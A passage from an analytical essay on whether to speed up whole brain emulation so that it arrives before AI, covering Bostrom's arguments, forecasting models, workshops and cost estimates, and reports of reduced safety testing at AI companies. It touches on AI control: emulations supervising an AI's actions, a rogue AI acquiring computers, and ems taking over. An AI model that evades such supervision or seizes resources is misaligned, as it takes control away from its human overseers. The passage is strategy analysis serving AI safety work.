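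His four conditions follow from all this. Promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who

- is very pessimistic about humans solving the control problem for AI,
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, about several rival powers emerging, or about a second transition,
- expects emulation and AI to arrive close together by default, and
- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

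The first two are hard to accept together. Someone who despairs of controlling AI would normally dread the second transition too, unless convinced that emulations would handle it much better than people.

In a note, Bostrom suggested that it was probably better to fund research on scanning than on modelling neurons, because scanning research would help AI developers less. If scanning were easy, the first emulations would also be copies of many different people, and computing power would more likely be the bottleneck for emulation, which should slow the takeoff.

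Eth favoured a different tool, tiny probes that could record activity inside synapses throughout a living brain. He doubted that slicing dead brains and experimenting on cells in dishes could ever reveal enough for an emulation, since so much of the brain's processing happens within cells. AI developers might manage without such detail, because they need only the general principles and can fill any gaps with their own inventions. He drew a J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to the brain. Safety falls at first, as the machine gets messier, and rises steeply near the end, as the machine begins to share human values. Probes might get a project past the low point of the curve.

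The probes would also speed up ordinary neuroscience, so they would favour neuromorphic over de novo AI. Eth accepted that drawback because he expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together. If neuromorphic AI is likely to come long before emulation, the probes would mostly bring the low point of the curve closer.

### Favouring a danger for the reaction it provokes

A person could accept every objection to a technology and still promote it in the hope of frightening others into preparing. Bostrom called such reasoning second-guessing. His main example comes from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology. According to this argument, a dangerous technology calls for a long period of serious preparation, but society will take the technology seriously and begin to prepare only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has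 further to go, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. On this reasoning, researchers should start at once because the technology is dangerous.

In a made-up example, a project that starts in 2015 might take 30 years and finish in 2045, while one that starts in 2030 might take 20 years and finish in 2050. The early start brings the danger forward by five years but allows ten more years of preparation. This gain depends on preparation starting when the research does. If society ignores the danger until the last ten years in either case, the early start only brings it five years sooner.

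A related argument is that small catastrophes are welcome because they might act as a vaccine against large ones. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 27*, one reader offered a milder version, in which people could speed up robotics. The reader considered robotics fairly harmless and thought visible robots would make the public take AI risk more seriously, but worried that more attention might also attract more developers, including careless ones.

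Bostrom described these arguments without endorsing them. Nobody can predict a message's effects through years of public debate, although he thought a campaigner might still act on the near-term effects and treat the rest as random. He objected more strongly on moral grounds, because if everyone says whatever they think will produce the right reaction, it gets harder to find out what anybody believes.

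In *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considered using the argument to defend his own work. He had joined two projects aimed at AGI even though he thought slower progress would usually be safer. Drexler's reasoning would have excused this, but it made him "very uneasy", and he described a debate in which people say only what is strategically best as a nightmare. A reader asked whether that was already the case. Häggström instead defended his work by arguing that raising the small share of AI researchers who cared about the control problem could do more good than his small contribution to AI research did harm.

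### What a race does to safety spending

The long head start in Bostrom's hopeful scenario helps only if the leading project feels able to use it for safety work. He argued that fiercer races make this less likely, even if the rival that a project fears doesn't exist. He wrote that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. A race can also stop projects from sharing ideas about safety, and a race between states could end in an attack on the leading state.

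To show how bad this could get, Bostrom used the 2013 racing model with equally capable teams. The team that takes the fewest precautions wins, so all of them spend nothing on safety. In *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's notes on this part of the book, Grace objected that a team would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a world worth having to a larger chance of winning a ruined one. In many models, competition would therefore reduce safety without eliminating it. Her objection holds whenever a more careful team keeps some chance of winning, but in Bostrom's extreme case any precaution guarantees defeat.

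Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy, questioned in the same notes whether safety and capability compete for resources. Customers might prefer careful companies, many AI researchers might care about safety for its own sake, and AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. One reader replied that if companies are going to be careful anyway, there is nothing to fix, and most of the good anyone can do is in cases where companies' interests work against safety. That is sensible advice about where to work, but it leaves open Brundage's question of how common those cases are. Bostrom's model can't be used to estimate this, because it assumes that precautions slow a team down.

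Another member of the group thought emulations were more likely than de novo AI to set off a race. Developers of de novo AI could hide the later stages of their work from rivals, who would not know they had a reason to hurry. Emulations that were copies of one another would realise at once that they were in a race. The early warning that Bostrom saw as an advantage of emulation has a similar drawback, because anything that lets safety researchers see emulation coming would also let competitors see it.

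## 2014–2022: Forecasts and results move apart

Bostrom thought emulation was most worth promoting if it and AI were likely to arrive close together, and the forecasts of 2014 allowed for that. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of four groups of AI experts, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The best-known forecast for emulation had its midpoint at 2064. These figures put emulation about 25 years after AI, but both dates were so uncertain that emulation could still have come first.

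### The latest of three dates

The 2064 figure comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, works out the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results spread. Sandberg ran 100,000 imaginary futures, each with its own random values for

- the level of detail a brain model needs, centred on the detailed electrical models that the 2008 workshop favoured,
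- the project's computing budget, from $1 million to $1 billion,
- the future price of computing, from an S-shaped curve fitted to past data,
- the year when serious work on scanning begins, at some point in the next 30 years,
- the time from then until scanning works, typically about ten years, and
- the time from the same start until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, with a much wider spread.

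The first three values give the year when the project can afford a big enough computer. Emulation then arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Emulation has to wait for the slowest of the technologies it needs, so its forecast date is later than the date for any one of them. If three independent technologies each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be only 12.5%. Each would need a 79% chance for the combined chance to reach 50%. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model because scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so they are not fully independent.

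| How the price of computing develops | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Futures where computing never gets cheap enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data (version 1.2) | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential, no limit | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates leave out the futures in the last column. If those count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and that figure assumes neuroscientists can eventually turn a scan into a working model. Hanson objected to an earlier version because its S-curve implied that computing would stop getting cheaper by about 2040. But removing the limit made the median date half a century later, because a steady exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

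Some later publications, including *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, mistakenly credit the 2064 date to the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap's table gave dates for affordable computers, without probabilities. The mistake makes 2064 look like the product of an expert workshop. The workshop supplied the level of detail, but Sandberg guessed the dates for scanning and neuroscience himself and told readers to take them "with a great deal of salt".

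He was least sure about neuroscience. Using similar problems to estimate how long a problem will take requires knowing which ones are similar, and he expected that to become clear too late to be useful. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When neuroscience or scanning came last, computers had often advanced a long way by then. In the most extreme quarter of those futures, a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked.

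### Hanson's three centuries

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected emulations, or "ems", to arrive within about a century, before other AI was halfway to human level. Most of the book uses standard economics and social science to describe the world that would follow, in which the economy doubles every few weeks and most ems are copies of a few hundred highly productive people.

The evidence for slow AI progress came from an informal survey that Hanson began in 2012. As Hanson explains in *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked researchers with about twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. He asked about subfields as people had defined them twenty years earlier, so that areas which had become fashionable through success wouldn't distort the answers. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at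 the same pace, then

years left = 20/f − 20

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | 0 |

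In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the forecasting group AI Impacts extrapolated all the answers and got a median date of 2392 for human-level AI. The same method gave 2056 for a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 2044, while answers from those with at least twenty years implied 2162, though only eight researchers were in the more experienced group.

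The weak point was the assumption that progress would continue at a constant pace. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years and its pace then starts to double every five years, it will cover the rest in about 29 years, rather than the 380 it would need at a constant pace. Hanson's own respondents gave some warning that progress could accelerate. In 2012, Mitchell and Shanahan had noticed no acceleration, but in 2015 and 2016, three respondents who worked on data analysis, language and robotics said that their subfields had sped up within the previous five years.

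The long estimates for language and analogy now look too long. Mitchell's research used puzzles about strings of letters, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". In about 2022, a critic of Hanson's method gave ten such puzzles to an OpenAI language model, which solved nine although nobody had programmed it to do so. A median across subfields is a sensible guide if each subfield has to reach human level separately, but one general method overtook several of them at once. Robotic grasping was harder to judge, and even the critic hesitated to give a figure for it.

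Hanson may still have been right that intelligence needs an enormous stock of knowledge and small tools. But people had already written much of it down, and a company could train a program on their writing in months. Hanson had given his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. After the book came out, he raised this to 80% because he doubted that any single team would invent general intelligence.

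Even on Hanson's assumptions, people would have little calendar time between emulation and AI. If AI were three centuries away at past rates of progress, the economy, which doubles about every fifteen years, would double twenty times before it arrived. If ems appeared halfway, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. That would feel like more than 800 years to an em running at a thousand times human speed, but everyone else would have less than a year to prepare for AI. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson advised people to "just prepare and wait", because ems could take over within five years of appearing.

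Critics replied that millions of fast ems working on AI would shorten those ten months. Hanson thought the pace of research grew more like the square root of the number of researchers, so 10,000 times as many researchers would make progress only 100 times as fast. He also expected em researchers to speed up other fields about as much as AI, which would leave the number of doublings roughly the same.

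### Eth's ranking and the tiny probes

Eth compared the three routes in 2017 and ranked emulation safest, de novo AI next and neuromorphic AI last. He cited two advantages of emulation that Bostrom had already weighed, inherited compassion and help with later AI. He also argued that an emulation would be easier to check, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to recognise antisocial tendencies. He thought small mistakes in an emulation would matter less, since brains tolerate minor disturbances. That tolerance is better evidence that an emulation would work than that it would behave well, because some brain injuries change a person's character but leave intelligence largely intact. An error in the emulation might do the same.

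Eth expected the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. He accepted that this might not hold in the economy Hanson described, where employers would choose the most profitable minds. But Hanson expected typical ems to be more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters than most people, which would help them handle AI.

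Eth's proposal to favour nanoscale neural probes built on a 2014 paper he co-wrote, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, which named such probes as one of the two biggest uncertainties about emulation. By 2017 he thought emulation was unlikely without them. Neuroscientists had once pictured neurons as simple switches joined by passive connections, but had since found that a neuron's branches do some of the computing, that neurons affect their neighbours through electric fields, and that other brain cells, called glia, influence the signals. Most of these discoveries had been surprises, and Eth expected more.

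The probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI, and an example shows why Eth accepted this. Suppose the gap between any two arrival dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If emulation is expected two years after neuromorphic AI, it has a 46% chance of arriving first, and speeding up emulation by five years raises that chance to 56%. If neuromorphic AI is expected 30 years after de novo AI, speeding up neuromorphic AI by five years raises its chance of arriving first from 7% to only 11%. In this example, the probes raise emulation's chance of arriving before neuromorphic AI more than they raise neuromorphic AI's chance of arriving before de novo AI.

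But if de novo AI is decades ahead of both brain-based routes, the probes mostly affect which of those two comes second. Eth wrote that very little AI research was aimed explicitly at AGI, but that soon changed. Probes advanced much more slowly. The leading new probe of 2017, Neuropixels, could record from hundreds of neurons at once, but it detected their electrical pulses from outside the cells and could not measure the chemistry inside them.

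### A human brain and a worm

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had threatened a boycott in an open letter. Many thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain and objected to how Markram and his colleagues ran the project. New managers took over in 2015 and concentrated on building shared tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, two kinds of brain-inspired computer and an online research service called EBRAINS, but it did not simulate a human brain. One expert quoted in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025)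 listed it among projects that "failed to deliver on their ambitious goals".

Markram's separate Swiss project, Blue Brain, did simulate a tiny piece of rat cortex in 2015. The model had about 31,000 neurons, one for every 2.8 million in a human brain. The team measured only a sample of the cells and their connections and used statistical rules to fill in the rest, so the model was a plausible piece of cortex rather than a copy of any particular rat's.

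The Human Brain Project is only weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because it never tried to scan a whole brain in fine detail and largely gave up its original goal after two years. But its record suggests that money and supercomputers can't replace missing measurements. A much cheaper project's experience supports this.

In 2011, volunteers began OpenWorm, an attempt to simulate *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. They wrote one program for the nervous system and another for the physics of the body. By 2013 their virtual worm could wriggle through water, but they had programmed the rhythm of its muscles themselves because the simulated neurons couldn't yet produce it. In 2022 they still had no worm whose simulated nervous system made it behave like a real one.

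The 1986 wiring map showed which neurons touched but not how strong each connection was, or whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. If each of a neuron's ten inputs could either excite or inhibit it, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, before considering their strengths. Worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch, and these signals don't appear in a wiring diagram. Only experiments on living worms could settle these questions. More recent models based on the wiring reproduce some specific worm behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

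### Why money worked for one and not the other

In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin remarks that a sensible futurist 25 years ago would have bet against seeing either technology in their lifetime. Digital intelligence then came from machine learning rather than brain measurement. In 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable parameters, could write passable essays and simple programs. ChatGPT brought such models to the public in November 2022.

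Computing power drove much of this. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Over eight years, that multiplies it by between 65,000 and 390,000. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training grows:

error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11%, if the model and its training data grow too. The return is small, but a company could predict it before spending the money.

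AI developers also had their data ready. The internet held vast amounts of text, and a program's guesses about the next word can be checked against the text itself, so nobody had to label the answers. Developers didn't need to know the right value for any of the 175 billion parameters, because any values that predicted the text well would do. An emulation, however, has to match one particular brain. Two sets of values might make a simulated worm wriggle equally well, and only more measurements could show which was closer to the real animal.

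Those measurements require microscopes, living tissue and skilled people. Money did speed up the mapping. In 2020 a team from the Janelia research campus and Google published a map of the wiring of about 25,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, which it had traced using machine learning. But few customers would pay for such a map, whereas AI companies could sell translation, search and advertising long before they had anything like AGI, and spend the income on larger models.

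More computing power alone would not have been enough to achieve emulation. Large clusters of graphics processors have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck now is data rather than hardware or algorithms. Hardware may still be the last obstacle, as it was in most of Sandberg's futures.

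In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power to work out how much computing it might take to train a transformative AI. Her median date for such an AI was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. Sandberg's forecast for brain emulation would have moved later over the same period. He had assumed that industrial-scale scanning would begin at a random point between 2014 and 2044, or in 2029 on average. It hadn't begun by 2022, which alone moves the average start to 2033.

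## 2022–2024: Proposals to speed up emulation as AI timelines shorten

By 2022 emulation looked further behind AI than it had for years, but more people in AI safety were asking how to speed it up. According to Foresight Institute, people in earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation would take a long time and had been very unsure about AGI. Many of them later came to expect that AGI would arrive soon, before anyone knew how to make it safe.

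Faster AI progress makes emulation less likely to come first, but it can also make coming first more valuable. Suppose a push for emulation has a 20% chance of making it come first when AI otherwise would, and that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The push then lowers the risk by 1 point on average. If AI speeds up, the chance of changing which comes first might fall to 5%. But if people also have less time to make AI safe, having emulation first might cut the risk by 20 points, and the push would still lower the risk by 1 point on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could become more pessimistic about emulation's chances and still want to fund it.

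### Emulations as supervisors

In a 2022 essay on an online forum, one writer argued for emulation before AI. The writer said emulated people would be more powerful than ordinary people but would keep human values, so others could trust their judgement about as much as anyone's.

The main benefit of emulations would be to make AI easier to supervise. Suppose an AI proposes a million actions a day and a person needs a minute to judge each one. Checking them all would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. One emulation running at a thousand times human speed could check them in under 17 hours, although it would need a thousand times the computing power of one running at human speed. Emulations would also narrow the gap in power between people and AI, because they share many of an AI's advantages.

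The author thought emulations might slow AI down too, by doing much of the work that companies want AI for. A society that had to deal with fast digital criminals, or with people secretly enslaving copies on private servers, would also learn to police its data centres. This would make it harder for a rogue AI to get hold of computers.

The author conceded that the economy would grow much faster with emulations. If AI's share of the economy halved while the economy grew fourfold, spending on AI would still double.

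In the comments, one reader thought that emulation research would mostly speed up AI, and that this was basically enough to reject the idea. The author replied that biology had inspired a lot of early AI but not much recent work, and that researchers could try to copy the brain without understanding it in too much detail. Another reader suggested keeping the research secret. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful* later developed the first reader's objection in full.

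Someone else pointed out that emulation was a long way off, while AI might arrive soon. The author agreed that emulation was a bad plan if AI was coming soon, but was unsure how soon AI would have to arrive for that to be true.

Another commenter feared that sadists could run huge numbers of emulated minds in extreme suffering, and would support slowing the research for that reason alone. The author answered that the essay was about whether emulations should come before or after AGI, not whether they should exist. This is only a partial reply, because earlier emulations would also give sadists an earlier start. The same commenter doubted that the first emulations would be trustworthy, given possible copying errors and their strange new surroundings.

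### Three conditions and a five-year plan

In May 2023, Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, brought thirty researchers to a two-day workshop near Oxford, chaired by Sandberg and Foresight's president, Allison Duettmann. According to Foresight, the strategy would work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and that effort did not create other risks or ethical problems.

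Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, gave the most optimistic talk and discussed uploading a human brain within five years. McIntyre thought a project could scan a whole brain, including every synapse, in a year for less than $100 million. Turning the scan into a working model is harder, and McIntyre hoped to do this with transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. Since transformers had learned the structure of language from examples, they might also learn how the brain's structure determines what it does. The project would practise on simpler brains first. McIntyre acknowledged that capturing how a brain learns would be difficult.

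David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, asked which approach to emulation could work if AI was ten years away. Dalrymple ruled out ordinary electron microscopy and preferred swelling the tissue and attaching glowing labels to the receptors at its synapses. Machines would slice the tissue, and many microscopes would image it in parallel. To learn how cells with a given structure behave, researchers would experiment on living slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish. An AI program would then use the results to fill in the missing values for the scanned brain.

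A ten-year project may take too long. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, told the same workshop that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, a ten-year emulation project that finishes on time has a 50% chance of beating it when the median arrival is ten years away, and a 25% chance when it is five years away. McIntyre's five-year project would have a 50% chance even with the five-year median, but only if it could be done in five years.

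Other speakers gave reasons to doubt that. Barry Bentley reported that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other pairs may be linked through a third neuron, so the figure doesn't mean that 99% of the worm's signalling bypasses its synapses. But Bentley argued that signals outside synapses, which a wiring map leaves out, matter more than most researchers assume. Renaud Jolivet raised a similar concern about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which almost nobody knew how to model. A working group that wanted to include glia and these other signals expected a complete model to take fifty years.

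### Matching AI on cost

Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, raised an economic problem. To be economically viable, Cannell argued, an emulation must cost no more than an AGI, counting the cost of preparing the brain, imaging it and running the result. Copying changes how much each of these costs matters. If F is the one-off cost of making the first emulation, N is the number of copies and r is the yearly cost of running one, then over one year

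cost per copy = F/N + r

In the long run, the cost of running an emulation matters more than the cost of scanning the brain, because copies share the cost of the scan. To use made-up prices, a $2 billion scan and model shared among a million copies comes to $2,000 each. But if an emulation costs $50,000 a year to run and an AI does the same work for $5,000, making more copies won't make the emulation competitive.

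Running costs are also hard to estimate. Michael Andregg of the computing company Fathom Radiant told the workshop that people often forget the cost of moving signals between processors. Networking equipment then cost about $10 for each gigabit per second, and a brain's neurons communicate constantly.

Emulations could help with safety without being cheaper than AI. Cannell thought a few expensive uploads might be worth paying for if they helped ensure that AGI behaved as people wanted, and a government could pay for a small team of supervisors. But emulations would need to be competitive with AI to reduce the demand for it or to check everything an AI does.

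The workshop's own grants were small compared with these plans. Participants voted for the project proposals they thought most promising, and the top three won development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The winners planned a survey of brain-imaging methods, which they expected to cost $5,000 to $50,000. The runners-up wanted to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that a memory had survived, at a cost of at least $550,000. Their grant paid someone to write the experimental plan. The third grant went towards mapping how brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, might reduce the risk from AI.

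The three grants total $6,000, while McIntyre's scan alone might have cost up to about 17,000 times as much. The grants were only meant to get projects started, but they were small even for that.

### Emulation without the wiring

Another proposal at the Oxford workshop would have avoided most of the neuroscience. The plan was to "upload" a mouse for about $10 million by filming and recording its whole life, then training a neural network to behave as the mouse did. Researchers would compare the network's responses to new tasks with those of the mouse at two years old, and scan the mouse's brain to check whether the network was functionally equivalent to it. The proposal came sixth of eight in the vote.

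Foresight calls such a model a "lo-fi" (low-fidelity) emulation, as opposed to a "hi-fi" one built from a detailed scan. Researchers building a lo-fi emulation may use recordings of brain activity as well as behaviour, but they don't need to know how each neuron works. They can use the same kinds of neural networks and computers as AI companies.

Some evidence suggests that training a network to imitate behavior can produce brain-like activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats moved. The network's activity closely resembled activity in the parts of the real rats' brains that control movement.

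But two networks can imitate the same behaviour and still differ in situations that the recordings don't cover. Mineault and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which may fail in rare situations because their training data contain so few examples of them. The problem is especially serious for safety, because no recording of a person's life shows what that person would do if they were copied a million times, ran a thousand times faster and gained control of an AI company. A hi-fi emulation might behave badly there too, but its reaction would come from the mechanisms of that person's brain, while a lo-fi model's reaction would be extrapolated from recordings of other situations.

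Some tests wouldn't reveal the difference. In the "embodied Turing test", which Mineault and colleagues discuss, judges watch an animal and try to tell whether it is real or virtual. A virtual beaver passes if it behaves the way beavers do, even if it doesn't do what one particular beaver would have done. A lo-fi human could pass a similar test by being a convincing person without being the trustworthy person its makers meant to copy.

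More data would help, but there isn't much yet. Mineault and colleagues found that public archives held about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals (a neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour). That is equivalent to recording all of a mouse's roughly 100 million neurons for two minutes. A model may not need every neuron, because much of their activity is redundant, but nobody knows how small a sample would be enough.

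Researchers can also combine the two approaches. According to Mineault and colleagues, several groups have found that models perform better in new situations when their connections have to match a real wiring map. But this requires the scan that lo-fi emulation was supposed to avoid.

### Sixty people in Berkeley

A year later Foresight held a larger workshop in Berkeley, California. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that more than sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders attended, and that they tried to estimate the cost and completion date of each route.

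| Target | Hi-fi emulation | Lo-fi emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | $30–400 million and 2–5 years for the wiring map | Over $20 million, 4 years |
| Macaque | No estimate | $100 million, 5–6 years |
| Human | $2–4 billion, about 10 years of research and 5 to build the first | $1–2 billion, 7 years |

Participants offered these figures as rough guesses for comparison, and didn't all agree on them. By these figures, a lo-fi human emulation would cost about half as much as a hi-fi one and arrive at least three years sooner. But the lo-fi working group separately estimated that a comprehensive human model would take up to 20 years, while the hi-fi group expected data on a human brain in 5 to 15, so the lo-fi route might not be faster.

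One advantage of lo-fi emulation, according to Rao, is that engineers could easily modify a model with ordinary AI methods. This makes it easier to correct a model's faults, but also easier for a careless or malicious developer to remove its scruples. The hi-fi group thought its own approach was safer but saw some benefit in combining the two.

Like Hanson and Shulman before her, Maria Avramidou of Oxford considered how competition among emulations could change their values, even if they began as faithful copies. She thought people could shape the emulations' environment to reward cooperation with humans instead.

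The numbers in Berkeley may have been bigger partly because of hopes for more funding. Foresight had begun giving AI safety grants in 2023, and its grantees included Catalin Mitelut, who was modelling rodent behaviour, and Logan Collins, who wanted to image swollen brain tissue with X-rays from a particle accelerator. Collins thought that one purpose-built X-ray line could image a whole human brain in about a year, and the workshop's estimate for building it was $10–20 million. He had warned in Oxford that seeing enough detail to trace the neurons might take longer. Halving the width of each imaged cube of tissue multiplies the number of cubes by eight, so imaging them at the same rate would take about eight years.

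Foresight also proposed a $20 million programme of grants and a grand prize for emulation, and said it would launch a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse brain. The mouse prize was more than 160 times the total of the Oxford grants, but only about a twentieth of the Berkeley participants' estimate of the cost of a lo-fi mouse.

### Most useful if it works

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a November 2024 paper by Mineault and colleagues, assesses several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. It mentions a recent workshop that identified emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience-based approach to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

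The rating comes from a two-hour meeting of 16 people in January 2023, which Thiergart and Norman (2023) describe in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. Participants sorted their ideas into six categories, including emulation and brain-computer interfaces, then split into groups that each ranked the categories on one measure. Nobody chose to rank them by cost, so the organisers did. With three other measures and 16 people, about five people probably produced each ranking.

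Participants ranked impact as if each approach were certain to succeed, ignoring how soon AI might arrive. For feasibility, they assumed that good enough instruments and AI methods already existed. If emulation still came last on feasibility, slow microscopes can't be the only reason. Participants must also have doubted the neuroscience, or doubted that a working emulation would help with AI safety.

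Rankings like these can't show whether emulation is a good bet. Suppose emulation has a 5% chance of success and would provide 10 units of safety if it succeeded, while some simpler method has a 40% chance and would provide 2 units. On average, emulation would provide 0.5 units and the simpler method 0.8. If successful emulation provided 20 units instead, its average would be 1 unit and it would be the better bet, but the rankings would be the same. Thiergart and Norman recommended exploring many approaches before putting most of the money into one.

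Mineault and colleagues were cautious about emulation too. They thought it easy to find flaws in Bostrom's reasons for expecting emulations to be safe, but pointed out that an emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives. They described detailed brain models as perhaps the most direct route to a humanlike AI, but not necessarily the most efficient one, much as aeroplanes can fly without copying birds' feathers.

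Their figures also show how much McIntyre's plan depended on new methods. Extrapolating from an estimate for a mouse, they calculated that mapping a human brain with existing electron microscopy would cost $20–59 trillion, at least 200,000 times McIntyre's figure. Most of that would go to paying people to correct mistakes made by the software that traces neurons, which would take 300,000 to a million person-years for a mouse brain alone. If researchers could give each neuron its own molecular "barcode", software might be able to trace it without human help. With this and other new methods, Mineault and colleagues thought a human map for under $1 billion could be possible in less than ten years.

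Recording from living brains was improving too, but much more slowly than AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* found that the number of neurons recorded at once was doubling every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI was doubling every 6 to 10 months. At these rates, the number of neurons recorded would grow over five years by a factor of about 2 with electrodes and 9 with imaging, while AI computing power would grow by a factor of 64 to 1,000. In a summary of the paper, the team conceded that neuroscience had moved "far too slowly" to affect AI in time and would have to speed up dramatically.

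They therefore proposed that researchers look for particular strengths of the human mind, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, and build those into AI instead of copying a whole person. The projects they thought a coordinated effort could take on within seven years included a simplified simulation of a mouse's cortex, but not an emulation of a human.

This plan fits short timelines better, because researchers could use each discovery without waiting for a complete brain. It also moves away from emulation towards neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom and Eth had ranked as the most dangerous of the three technologies. Mineault and colleagues hoped to avoid this danger by choosing projects that would improve safety without making AI much more capable. Steven Byrnes has made a similar argument for mapping the circuits behind human social instincts. The danger remains if AI companies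 use only the discoveries that make AI more capable.

### What became of the plans

The Oxford participants had wanted to update the 2008 roadmap in time for the 2024 workshop. They missed that date, and another group in Berkeley was still planning the new version, which it thought would take a few more months. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, whose lead author Zanichelli had attended both workshops, later covered many of the same topics.

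Funding remained a problem. When Foresight Institute announced its *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop*, it said the field had been held back partly by a lack of funders willing to support goals that sounded like science fiction. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task" and describes the work as scattered among academic laboratories, whereas McIntyre had wanted something closer to an industrial project.

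The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* in 2025 did not expect emulations soon, and thought any that came would probably arrive in the distant future or after AGI. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the Oxford workshop as a sign of renewed interest in emulation. By December 2026, three and a half years had passed of both McIntyre's five and Dalrymple's ten.

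## 2023–2026: What competition has done to safety work at AI companies

Much of the case for speeding up emulation rested on the fear that competition between AI companies would lead to disaster. Emulation projects don't compete with one another to a comparable degree, so only AI development provides evidence of how competition between developers affects safety work.

Competition could lead companies to finish dangerous systems sooner, test each model for fewer days before releasing it, or give safety a smaller share of their staff and computers. Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases twelve a year with a week of testing each. Testing per model has fallen by 96% but testing per year by only 54%, and the company's longer-term safety research may not have changed.

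### From months of testing to days

The best-known evidence is about testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper also found that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes had less than a week by 2025. The word "reckless" in its title came from someone who was testing the models at the time.

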